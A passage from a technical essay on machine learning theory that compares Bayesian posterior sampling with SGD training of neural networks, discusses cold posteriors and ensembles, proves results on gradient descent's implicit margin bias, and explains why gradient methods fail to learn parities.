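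They ran three chains on 512 of Google's AI chips and kept 240 samples from each. This took as much computation as more than 60 million passes through the data, while training one SGD network took 500 passes. All methods learned from the same 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. The corrupted images are CIFAR-10 test images with 16 kinds of distortion at several intensities.

| Method | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on corrupted images | Same top label as HMC, ordinary images |
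|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |

The 94.0 per cent in the first row is the agreement between one HMC chain and the other two combined, so it is roughly the highest agreement another method could reach.

On ordinary images at T = 1, the Bayesian average was 6 percentage points more accurate than SGD and 1 point more accurate than the ensemble. The gain came from averaging, since single HMC samples were less accurate than SGD networks. So SGD fails even the weakest test of being Bayesian here, which is that one trained network should resemble one draw from the posterior.

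On corrupted images, HMC did no better than a single SGD network and much worse than the ensemble. Izmailov and colleagues reproduced this on handwritten digits with added noise. At one noise level, SGD classified almost 60 per cent of the digits correctly and a single HMC sample about 20 per cent. They suggest that a posterior sample fits the training data less closely than an SGD solution does, and that averaging samples makes up for this on ordinary images but not on distorted ones. At a temperature of T = 0.001, the gap between HMC and SGD on the digits closed.

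### Did the chains reach the posterior?

In the online post *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, Lucius Bushnaq argues that HMC was not sampling the posterior. Bushnaq holds a version of the volume hypothesis, under which SGD should do no better than exact Bayesian updating, and read the paper as finding that SGD did better. But HMC did worse than SGD only on distorted images. Bayesian updating is optimal on average when the data come from the prior, but it is not guaranteed to be optimal on images that differ from the training set.

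The technical part of the objection is stronger. Izmailov and colleagues had checked convergence with the statistic R̂, which compares the variance of all chains pooled with the variance inside a single chain. It is near 1 if every chain explores the same region. For the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 test images, 91 per cent of the R̂ values were below 1.1, but some individual weights had very large values. Bushnaq points out that the posterior is a distribution over weights, so chains can agree about predictions and still sample basins in the wrong proportions. According to the post, the chains may jump quickly between basins and spend too much time in small ones. A reply agreed and called the error elementary.

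Large R̂ values for weights don't show whether the chains have sampled the posterior over functions well. Swapping two hidden units together with their connections leaves the network's function unchanged, so a layer of 16 units has about 2 × 10¹³ equivalent orderings. Chains that start near different orderings will disagree about individual weights even if each samples the functions correctly. Fast jumping is also unlikely to be the problem, because the acceptance rule leaves the posterior unchanged, and a chain that moved freely would sample each basin in proportion to its posterior probability. The greater danger is that all the chains miss some large basin, which Izmailov and colleagues accept they can't rule out. Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, saw possible signs of this in much smaller networks, where HMC fitted a noisy curve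 accurately but gave intervals that were too narrow.

### Why cold, when wrong regressions need warm?

In Grünwald and van Ommen's regressions, a wrong model needed a warm posterior, with the likelihood raised to a power of about 0.4. Wenzel and colleagues' networks were surely wrong too, yet they did better with powers of 10 or more. Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, a thesis, explains the difference by underfitting. If we raise the likelihood to a power λ, the total training log-loss, averaged over the tempered posterior, changes at the rate

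d(training loss)/dλ = −(variance of the log-likelihood across the posterior)

This is never positive, so a colder posterior always fits the training data at least as well. If it also predicts new data better, the ordinary posterior was underfitting, since another distribution does better on both training and new data. If it predicts new data worse, the ordinary posterior may have been overfitting, and a warmer one may predict better. In the regressions, the prior favoured the right line, but the posterior shifted towards wiggly curves. The ResNet-20's prior favoured functions that ignore the image, and a cold posterior moves further away from them.

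This account describes the effect but doesn't explain its cause. The best-supported cause is data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly flipped and shifted copies of each image. With Wenzel and colleagues' shifts and flips, one image has 162 versions, but the sampler counts them all as one example. Izmailov and colleagues reran the original code with and without augmentation. The two kinds of normalisation in the table rescale signals inside the network.

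| Training images | Normalisation | Accuracy at T = 1 | Accuracy at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented | Batch | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Augmented | Filter response | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Not augmented | Batch | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Not augmented | Filter response | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Without augmentation, T = 1 was better. The cold posterior effect also did not appear on the film reviews, where the same code with its default settings gave 85.5 per cent accuracy at T = 1 instead of the 81 per cent Wenzel and colleagues had reported. *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022) likewise finds that the effect nearly vanishes in all its examples without augmentation.

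But the highest accuracy in the table comes from a cold posterior with augmentation, so switching augmentation off removes the cold posterior effect but also lowers accuracy. Zhang reports that Nabarro and colleagues built a likelihood in 2022 that treats the augmented copies properly, and that the effect persisted.

Other explanations account for part of the cold posterior effect. One is that CIFAR-10's creators selected images with clear labels. If a dataset keeps an image only when three people independently agree on its label, that label counts as three ordinary labels, so raising its likelihood to the power of 3 is correct. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) reports that such curation explains only some of the effect. Better priors help in some cases, but priors with heavier tails or correlated weights did not remove the effect for convolutional networks with data augmentation.

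Zhang also shows that a tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior of a different model. For a coin with probability p of heads and a power of 2, the likelihood of one head is

p² = [p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)] × [p² + (1 − p)²]

The first bracket is a proper probability of heads, so it can serve as a new likelihood. The second bracket doesn't depend on the outcome, so we can move it into the prior. It is 0.5 for a fair coin and 0.82 for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. After 100 tosses, the new prior favours the biased coin over the fair one by an extra factor of (0.82/0.5)¹⁰⁰, or about 10²¹. A cold posterior is therefore like the posterior of a Bayesian who was confident beforehand that outcomes are hardly random, a belief that suits clearly labelled photographs. The analogy is imperfect because this prior gets more extreme with every example, and the cold average still predicts with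 the original probabilities, not the new ones.

### When an average beats the posterior

Problems caused by augmentation and poor priors can in principle be fixed, but Bayesian averaging also has a weakness that remains even with exact computation and a sensible prior. Suppose the model class contains two coins, with probabilities of heads 0.2 and 0.8, and the true coin is fair. Each coin has an expected log loss of 0.916 nats per toss, the average of ln(1/0.2) and ln(1/0.8). Their equal mixture predicts 0.5 and has an expected loss of 0.693, the lowest possible.

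The Bayesian starts with this mixture and abandons it after one toss. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by 4, and each tail divides them by 4, so

odds = 4^(heads − tails)

After 54 heads and 46 tails, the odds are 65,536 to 1 in favor of the 0.8 coin, and the Bayesian predicts heads with probability 0.8. The difference between the number of heads and tails keeps drifting up and down, so the posterior will keep switching between the two coins forever, as Demski and Garrabrant warned. Over the 100 tosses, the Bayesian's total loss is 86.8 nats, within ln 2 of the 0.8 coin's 86.1, as the mixture bound guarantees. Keeping equal weights on the two coins would have given a loss of 69.3 nats.

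Thomas Minka's note *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* explains that posterior weights express uncertainty about which single hypothesis produced all the data, and are not the weights that make the best blend. To get a blend from Bayes' rule, we have to put blends in the class, for example by adding the hypothesis that each toss uses the 0.8 coin with probability w. The posterior for w then settles at 0.5. Sheinkman and Wade make the same criticism of averaging over models and try stacking instead, which chooses the weights whose blend predicts held-out data best. With 54 per cent heads, stacking would give the 0.8 coin a weight of 0.57 and predict 0.54.

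Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, traces the problem to the PAC-Bayes bound that the ordinary posterior minimises. That bound limits the average loss of the members, but the loss of a model average is that of the averaged prediction, which is never higher than the members' average loss. With the two coins, every choice of weights has the same average loss of 0.916, so minimising it does not favour equal weights. Masegosa proves that, in general, minimising the average loss also gives the best model average only if no blend beats the best single member. A class that contains the truth meets this condition.

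Masegosa's second-order bound subtracts a reward for disagreement:

loss of the average ≤ average loss − V

V = average over outcomes of (variance of the members' probabilities) / (2 × highest probability²)

Here the highest probability is the largest that any member gives to the outcome, and the variance is taken across the weighted members. For weights w and 1 − w on the two coins, the variance is 0.36w(1 − w) and the highest probability is 0.8 for either outcome. V is therefore largest at equal weights, where it is 0.09/1.28 = 0.07. The bound becomes 0.846, still well above the true 0.693, but its minimum is now correctly at equal weights. If the truth were the 0.8 coin, moving weight to the other coin would raise the average loss by 0.83 nats per unit of weight, and V would offset at most 0.28 of that, so the bound would be lowest with all the weight on the 0.8 coin.

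With real data, Masegosa estimates V on the training set and adds a KL penalty for moving away from the prior. In one example, the data are noisier than a linear model assumes, and the new posterior widens the forecasts by spreading out the line's intercept. This improves the forecasts but leaves more uncertainty about the parameters than the data warrant, as in Ray and colleagues' regression. Wenzel and colleagues thought Masegosa's posteriors were a promising target, but not a full explanation of cold posteriors. Rewarding disagreement favours a wider posterior, whereas cooling narrows it.

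### Are deep ensembles Bayesian?

A deep ensemble gives each network an equal vote however well it fits, so the votes can't drift as posterior weights can. This works well for the fair coin. But if the true coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the 0.8 coin alone has an expected log loss of 0.639 nats, while the equal mixture has 0.693. An ensemble's log loss is never higher than the average of its members' losses, but it can be higher than that of its best member.

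Some researchers regard ensembles as a crude Bayesian average, because each trained network is at a peak of the posterior density. Wild and colleagues (2023) and others object that the members can only be at peaks, whereas the posterior also covers the space around them, so even an infinitely large ensemble would not converge to the posterior (summarised in McAfee and Barnes, 2025, *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*). However, methods that are guaranteed to converge to the posterior have not beaten plain ensembles.

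Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, reply that ensembles are exactly Bayesian if the prior is learned from the data, by choosing the prior that makes the training data most probable. Such a prior must put all its weight on the best-fitting settings. These settings fit equally well, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged and the posterior equals the prior. If every member of an ensemble is one of these settings, equal weights on the members form such a prior, and the ensemble's average is the Bayesian model average.

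The proof is correct but justifies very little, because a prior with all its weight on one best-fitting network satisfies the same conditions. The theorem therefore supports a single SGD network just as well as an ensemble, and it doesn't favour equal votes over any other weighting. A prior chosen after seeing the data also loses the guarantees that made the Bayesian label attractive, since the simple PAC-Bayes bounds require a prior fixed in advance. The HMC comparison is more informative. The ensemble agreed with HMC's top labels as often as SGLD did, and SGLD was designed to sample the posterior. By that measure, ensembles are about as Bayesian as a standard approximate method, and both differ noticeably from HMC.

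### Networks trained to give Bayesian answers

We can avoid sampling a network's weights by training it to produce Bayesian forecasts. A prior-data fitted network is a transformer trained on a huge number of artificial datasets drawn from a chosen prior. Given a new table of examples, it predicts the missing labels in one pass. As in Genewein and colleagues' experiments, the Bayesian forecast under that prior achieves the lowest possible training loss.

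In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) measured how closely these networks approximate Bayesian inference. They used small random neural networks to label realistic tables, and computed reference forecasts with 24 sampling chains per table. The reference forecasts were slightly better, by a margin that depended on which table sizes had been common in training.

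Without a reference, they compared networks that differed only in their random seeds and training data. The average error of several networks splits exactly into two parts:

average error = error of the blended prediction + gain from blending

For the coins 0.2 and 0.8, the blend has no error, so the gain is the full 0.223 nats. We can estimate the gain without knowing the right answer, but the estimate doesn't include errors that all the networks share. With more artificial training data, the networks' estimation error fell 30- to 50-fold, but their disagreement about top labels on real tables fell much less. For one architecture, it fell from 9.1 to 7.6 per cent over the later part of the range of training data. Raising the number of weights from 1.5 million to 9 million reduced the disagreement from 7.5 to 5.9 per cent.

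SGD can find networks that imitate a Bayesian well, but separate runs still end at networks that differ on unusual inputs. Averaging the predictions of eight such networks (four for the largest size) improved the log-loss by 1.7 to 3.1 per cent. Also sampling weights around each network improved it by at most another 0.4 per cent, which suggests that most of the useful variety is between runs.

The imitation can be checked because Hülskamp and colleagues chose the prior and generated the data from it. For a ResNet-20 trained on photographs, nobody knows the right prior, so Izmailov and colleagues compared SGD with the posterior under a convenient one, an independent Gaussian for each weight. A mismatch could therefore mean that SGD departs from Bayesian learning, or only that it departs from that prior. If we can choose the prior freely after training, as in Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues' proof,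 no set of equally good fits could count as a mismatch.

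## Proofs about which solution gradient descent selects

We can also study SGD without choosing a prior, by proving where training must end. When many weight settings fit the training data perfectly, the loss alone doesn't determine which one training reaches, so the result depends on the optimiser's path. The optimiser's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others is called its implicit bias. With squared error, as we saw, gradient descent on a linear model ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting point. With log-loss, when a classifier separates its training data, the loss has no minimum at finite weights, and the starting point matters much less.

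### Weights that grow forever

Take a classifier that gives an input x the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and labels it positive if the score is above zero. Its only training example is the point (2, 1), with a positive label. For large scores s, the log-loss is almost exactly e^(−s), so we use that as the loss. Every step of gradient descent adds a multiple of (2, 1) to the weights. If the steps are tiny and the weights start at zero, the score grows at the rate 5e^(−s), where 5 is the squared length of (2, 1). Therefore

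s = ln(5t + 1)

(w₁, w₂) = (0.4, 0.2) × ln(5t + 1)

where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. The loss falls like 1/t and the weights grow without limit, but ever more slowly.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that when a linear classifier can separate the data, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. After t steps, the weights are ŵ ln t plus a remainder, which stays bounded for almost all datasets. Here ŵ points in the direction of the maximum-margin separator and is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a score of at least 1, counting scores for negative examples with the opposite sign.

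This happens because examples with low scores dominate the gradient. If two examples have scores of 5 and 10, the first one's coefficient in the gradient is e⁵, or about 150, times the second's. Once both scores have doubled, it is about 22,000 times the second's. In the long run, only the examples nearest the boundary move the weights, so the final direction is a combination of those examples with non-negative coefficients. That property characterises the maximum-margin separator. The initial weights don't affect the final direction because their contribution stays fixed while the weights grow without bound.

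But the weights approach this limit very slowly. Suppose training on (2, 1) starts from the weights (0.45, −0.89), which have length 1 and are perpendicular to that point. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights are still about 10 degrees from the final direction after a million steps, even though the loss has fallen to about 0.000002. Getting within one degree takes about 10⁵⁶ steps.

Soudry and colleagues also trained an image network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data. Between passes 50 and 4,000, the error on held-out images fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent, while the log-loss on the same images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The linear theory predicts this pattern. The boundary keeps improving, but the growing weights make the classifier more confident, which increases the log-loss on the images it still gets wrong.

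### Three optimisers, three answers

Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Sign-based descent moves every weight by the same amount, using only the gradient's sign, and coordinate descent moves only the weight with the largest gradient. On the example (2, 1) they end in different directions:

| Method | Final direction | Score of the new point (−1, 1.5) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
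| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | −0.5 | Negative |
| Sign-based descent | (1, 1) | 0.5 | Positive |
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | −1 | Negative |

The data, the class and the loss are the same in every row.

Each method still maximises a margin, but with a different measure of the size of the weights. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* for steepest descent, which takes whichever step of a given size lowers the loss most. Steepest descent is gradient descent if we measure size by Euclidean length, sign-based descent if we use the largest absolute weight, and coordinate descent if we use the sum of absolute weights. For any such measure, and with small enough steps, the direction of the weights converges to the separator with the largest margin among weights of size 1, if that separator is unique.

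No single method is best for every problem. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) connects each method to a kind of robustness. If we limit the total absolute change to an input's coordinates, the sign-based separator is the most robust. Flipping its label for (2, 1) takes a total change of 3, compared with 2.5 for gradient descent's separator and 2 for coordinate descent's. If we limit the largest change to any coordinate, coordinate descent's separator is the most robust.

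The starting point and step size sometimes affect the final direction of the weights. AdaGrad divides each weight's step by the square root of the sum of its past squared gradients. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that this sum stays bounded on separable data, so early gradients keep influencing the final direction.

### Margins in neural networks

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the result to networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L. Networks of ReLU units without bias terms have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. The normalised margin is the smallest score on the training set divided by the length of the weight vector raised to the power L. Lyu and Li proved that once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly,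 a smoothed version of this margin never decreases. Any direction the weights settle into is a KKT point of the margin problem, so it satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum.

This again takes very long training. On handwritten digits with a constant learning rate, the normalised margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes. When Lyu and Li raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached 0.0012, with a training loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proved similar results for nearly homogeneous networks, including some with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

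A KKT point may not be a maximum, just as a point with zero gradient may not be a minimum. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, give an example with two hidden ReLU units and two positive examples, (1, 1/4) and (−1, 1/4). Suppose that the first unit starts out active on both examples, with a positive outgoing weight, and the second is active on neither. The second unit then has zero gradient and never changes, so the first has to fit both examples alone. To give each example a score of 1, its squared weights must sum to at least 8. With one unit for each example, a total of 3.9 would be enough, so training ends with about half the attainable margin. If the starting weights are Gaussian, about one run in 160 starts this way (counting the case with the units swapped). Vardi and colleagues also proved that fully connected linear networks do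 reach the global maximum.

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a case with squared error in which gradient descent doesn't minimise any measure of size. The learner has to complete the table

W = [ ? 1 ; 1 0 ]

using a product of two or more matrices, as in the matrix factorisation that Alexander and colleagues studied for random search. Common measures of size are smallest when the missing entry is 0, and any norm is smallest when it lies in some bounded range. But with probability at least one half over small random starts, gradient descent drives the missing entry towards infinity.

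This happens because, under Razin and Cohen's assumptions, the determinant of W keeps its initial sign during training. Half of the starts make it positive. Every perfect fit has determinant −1, so these runs can approach one but never reach it. When the bottom-right entry has fallen to 0.01 and the two off-diagonal entries are 1, a positive determinant requires the missing entry to exceed 100. As that entry grows, the rows of W become almost multiples of each other, so W gets close to rank 1. Razin and Cohen therefore suggest that gradient descent minimises rank rather than any norm.

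### Adam and Muon

Most large models are trained with Adam or a variant of it rather than plain SGD. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. On the single example (2, 1), this gives both weights equal steps, as in sign-based descent. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam on linear classifiers generally tends to the same kind of margin as sign-based descent, if every step uses the full training set and the learning rate decays suitably. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends the result to smooth homogeneous networks whose weights converge in direction.

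Batch size can affect which separator an optimizer selects. On some datasets, Adam can reach gradient descent's separator instead of its usual one if it processes one example at a time, according to *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025). Sign-based descent with momentum keeps its own bias at any batch size.

The learning rate schedule matters too. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) proves that with a constant learning rate and more than two layers, Adam's limit depends on the history of the run. With the usual settings, the training loss eventually shrinks by a factor of e about every 2,000 steps, so squared gradients shrink about as fast as their old values decay in Adam's running average. The large early gradients therefore never drop out of the average, and they fix a permanent scale for each weight. Adam then maximises a margin, but the measure of weight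 size that defines this margin differs from run to run. For deep linear networks, the paper proves that no fixed convex measure of size can describe all the runs.

They tested the theory on three-layer ReLU networks that separated even from odd digits. Only fast-decaying learning rates led to large sign-based margins. With a constant rate, the run they used to compute the weight scales had a larger margin, measured with those scales, than four other runs.

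Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, has a similar gap between theory and practice. In its ideal form, it keeps the gradient matrix's singular directions but sets its non-zero singular values to 1. If we write our example as the matrix diag(2, 1), gradient descent ends in the direction of diag(2, 1) and ideal Muon in the direction of the identity matrix. Real implementations approximate this operation with a few polynomial steps, after dividing the gradient by its length plus a small constant. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) proved in *From Spectral to Frobenius* that, for linear classifiers, this version ends at the same separator as gradient descent. This happens because, once the gradient is much smaller than the constant, the division no longer normalises it and the polynomial steps only multiply it by a fixed number.

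With Muon's usual constant of 10⁻⁷, this happens only at a tiny loss. For log-loss and examples of length 1, the theorem also requires a learning rate below about 10⁻⁹, much smaller than people use. So the result is better evidence that limits are fragile than that Muon behaves like gradient descent in ordinary training.

### The best in class

If the data are not separable, gradient descent can find the best predictor in its class. Suppose four examples share the input (1, 0), three of them positive and one negative. The log-loss has a finite minimum at w₁ = ln 3, which gives a probability of 3/4 for a positive label. If we add a positive example at (0, 1), w₂ grows like ln t after t steps, while w₁ still settles at ln 3. *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018) proved that any dataset splits in this way into a separable part and a remainder. The separable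 part sets the direction in which the weights grow, and the remainder has a unique finite optimum, which gradient descent reaches.

When no direction separates any of the data, the whole solution is finite. As the number of examples grows with the number of input features fixed, the solution approaches the linear predictor with the lowest expected log-loss, even if the true probabilities are not of the logistic form. That predictor may not have the lowest error rate. The proof also relies on the loss having no bad local minima, which is not true of neural networks in general.

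A model that fits noisy labels perfectly can predict worse than the best model in its class. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies logistic regression with more weights than examples, where some model in the class gives the true label probabilities. If gradient descent stops early, its expected log-loss on new data approaches the best possible. If it runs to convergence, that loss grows without limit. To get close to the best possible error rate, early stopping needs a number of examples that is polynomial in the problem's size, while any method that fits every label needs exponentially many.

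The harm done by fitting the training data perfectly varies. Suppose a tenth of all labels, in both training and test data, are flipped at random, so no classifier can have an error below 10 per cent on new examples. A learner that copies the label of the nearest training example errs when either the copied label or the new example's label is flipped, but not both. This happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 per cent of the time if the training examples are dense. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) calls this tempered overfitting. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches 10 per cent as the data accumulate, and catastrophic if it approaches the error of random guessing. The paper finds that deep networks used in practice are usually tempered.

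All perfect fits memorise the same noise, about 0.47 bits per label here. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) explains that they differ in how much of this noise affects predictions on new inputs. Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025) proved in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification* that maximum-margin linear classifiers can be benign even with noisy labels, for a range of data sources. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (2025) comes close to this for small ReLU networks, but uses specially chosen starting weights that confine each memorised error to a small neighbourhood. Ordinary training seems to do worse. In *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022), an 18-layer network trained by SGD on CIFAR-10 with 10 to 60 per cent of the labels flipped was more accurate midway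 through training than at the end.

A posterior restricted to perfect fits has the same problem. Some network can encode the flipped labels in about 0.47 bits per example, so guess-and-check needs roughly 2^(0.47N) draws to fit N examples. By Buzaglo and colleagues' counting argument, the search is unlikely to return a function with error e unless (1 − e)^N is at least about 2^(−0.47N), so the error is probably at most about 28 per cent. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves results of this kind for deep networks with binary weights. The problem comes from requiring a perfect fit, and a Bayesian whose likelihood allowed for flipped labels would avoid it.

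### Margins and posteriors

Even with clean labels, margin selection and posterior sampling give different predictions. Suppose the prior is uniform over weight directions. After the example (2, 1), the posterior is uniform over the half of those directions that fit it, and a classifier drawn from it labels (−1, 1.5) positive 46 per cent of the time. Gradient descent eventually labels that point negative in every run, so an ensemble of fully converged runs would show no uncertainty about this label.

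The posterior's average prediction may still agree with gradient descent's. *Kernel Interpolation as a Bayes Point Machine* (2021) analyses the Bayes point, a single classifier at the posterior's centre of mass, as an approximation to the majority vote of classifiers drawn from the posterior. In this example, the centre of mass points towards (2, 1), the same direction as gradient descent's solution.

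With two examples, gradient descent can disagree even with the posterior's majority vote. Let (1, 0) and (0, 3) both be positive. Only classifiers with two positive weights fit them, so the posterior's centre points towards (1, 1). The maximum-margin separator points towards (3, 1), because the second example is longer and needs less weight to reach the same score. Gradient descent eventually labels (1, −2) positive, but only 30 per cent of posterior draws do. Shrinking the second example to (0, 1) would turn gradient descent's separator towards (1, 1) but leave the posterior unchanged, because the same classifiers would still fit.

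In Bayesian terms, gradient descent finds the posterior's peak. Lyu and Li note that minimising the log-loss plus a penalty on the squared weights leads to the same maximum-margin direction as gradient descent when the penalty shrinks to zero. The minimum of this penalised loss is the most probable weight setting in the posterior under a very wide Gaussian prior. But most weights are large under such a prior, so every separating direction fits the data almost perfectly, and the posterior's mass spreads over all of these directions, not just the maximum-margin one.

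These proofs don't contradict the experiments in which SGD reached functions about as often as sampling from the posterior did, because Mingard and colleagues stopped their runs at the first perfect fit, long before the starting weights had stopped mattering. Peleg and Hein's results fit the margin account better, since further training improved networks that random search had found. In a nonlinear network, different starting weights can also lead to different KKT points, and the theorems don't give the probability of each. We could calculate one of these probabilities for Vardi and colleagues' two-unit network, but for larger networks we still have to estimate them by counting training runs.

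## Predictors that gradient descent fails to find

The proofs in the last section assume that training reaches a perfect fit. But training can miss a good predictor even when some setting of the weights computes it. The standard example is parity, where the inputs are random strings of n bits and the label depends on whether the string has an odd number of ones in a fixed but unknown subset of positions. There are 2ⁿ subsets, so 30 bits give about a billion possible parities.

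A Bayesian who gives every parity equal prior weight identifies the right one after little more than n examples. Any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all strings, so each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones. With 30 bits and 40 examples, an average of about 0.001 wrong parities remain. Each example is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, so a computer can find the subset quickly by Gaussian elimination (the usual way to solve linear equations), without checking every parity.

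Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) showed in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* that a network with one hidden layer of 3n/2 ReLU units can also compute any parity of n bits. They then trained networks of 10n units by gradient methods on randomly chosen parities. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n grew, and at around 30 bits it stayed no better than guessing.

SGD's failure to learn parities is a clear departure from posterior sampling. Random weights rarely compute a parity, so a Bayesian with a prior over network weights would need more than 40 examples. But by Buzaglo and colleagues' counting argument, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of one over the parity's prior probability. For a parity network of 45 hidden units, that logarithm is roughly proportional to the number of weights, about 1,400. In the repeated-training experiments, SGD matched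 the posterior best when the posterior was concentrated on a few functions, but here the posterior concentrates on one function that SGD doesn't find.

### A gradient that hardly depends on the target

Write p(x) for the network's output, h(x) for the label (+1 or −1), and g(x) for the rate at which the output changes with one particular weight. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for that weight is

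average of p(x) g(x) − average of h(x) g(x)

Only the second average depends on which parity is right. Different parities are uncorrelated, and there are as many of them as there are strings, so they act like perpendicular axes in the space of functions. By Pythagoras' theorem,

sum over all 2ⁿ parities h of (average of h(x) g(x))² = average of g(x)²

If g(x) is typically about 1 in size, the squared signal for a randomly chosen parity is therefore about 2⁻ⁿ. For 30 bits, the signal is the square root of that, about 1/33,000. A single example contributes noise of size 1, so we would have to average about a billion examples to detect the signal. At 60 bits, the signal is about a billionth, which is below the relative precision of 32-bit floating-point numbers.

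Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that, for any architecture, the variance of the whole gradient across the possible parities is at most G²/2ⁿ, where G² bounds the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output. A wider or deeper network doesn't help unless G² grows exponentially with n.

The argument applies to averaged gradients that contain some error. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, state the conditions for gradient descent on the exact expected loss, with a network of polynomial size, any starting weights, and a little Gaussian noise added at every step. For large enough n, this method can't predict parities with accuracy above 1/2 + 2^(−n/10) if it takes fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, the noise variance is at least 2^(−n/10), and the learning rate and the range of the derivatives are at most 2^(n/10). At n = 300, these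 limits are about a billion steps and a variance of about one billionth. Without noise, specially chosen starting weights could amplify the tiny signal.

Noise this small in the labels would not stop us from learning the parity, because we could round it away and use Gaussian elimination as before. The difficulty comes from working with averages. Michael Kearns proved in 1998 that no efficient algorithm can learn parities from statistical queries, which return only the approximate average of some quantity over the data. Gradient descent with noisy averages learns from queries of this kind.

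Gradient descent can fail even when there are no bad local minima. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, studied tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs through a tree of multiplications and can express parities. They proved that if the network can express the target, every local minimum with the smallest possible weights is a global minimum. But around a half-learned parity of n bits, there is a saddle point where the loss falls no faster than the distance moved, raised to a power of about n/2. With 30 bits, a move of 0.1 would change the loss by around 10⁻¹⁵.

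### Three bits out of fifty

Parity is easier to learn if only a few bits matter. If we know that exactly three of 50 bits are relevant, but not which three, there are 19,600 candidates. A Bayesian who gives each candidate equal weight needs about 24 examples to reduce the average number of wrong candidates that still fit the data to 0.001. A statistical-query algorithm needs on the order of nᵏ queries for k relevant bits out of n, if the errors in the averages it receives have a constant size.

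SGD gets near this limit. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained 15 kinds of network on parities with k = 2 to 4 relevant bits out of n = 10 to 30. For every kind of network and every batch size from 1 to 1,024, some learning rate led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, though that power increased for larger n. In most runs, including those with three relevant bits out of 50, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell suddenly.

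The timing of training runs suggests that SGD doesn't find the answer by chance, although it looks that way. If training were guessing among the candidates, the first step would be the most likely to succeed, and some runs would finish early by luck, but none of a million runs did. Runs from the same starting weights took similar times even with different batches. Widening the network also stopped helping at some point, whereas random search would keep getting faster with more units searching in parallel.

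Barak and colleagues trace the progress to small differences in the gradient. Take a single ReLU unit with all its weights equal to 1 and inputs of ±1, and let the loss reward correlation between output and label. The gradient for weight i is then, apart from its sign, the average of

label × xᵢ × (1 if the inputs sum to at least zero, otherwise 0)

The label is the product of the relevant inputs. Multiplying it by a relevant xᵢ removes that input from the product, while multiplying by an irrelevant one adds that one. A majority vote correlates more strongly with short products than with long ones, so the weights on relevant inputs get larger gradients.

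With two relevant bits out of 51, the gradient is 0.056 for the relevant weights and 0.0011 for the others. Averaging over 5,000 examples leaves noise of about 0.01, which is small enough to tell the two groups apart. With four relevant bits, even the relevant weights have a gradient of only 0.0011, so distinguishing them equally well takes about 2,400 times as many examples. The weights move steadily in the right direction throughout the plateau, but the error doesn't improve until they have moved far enough.

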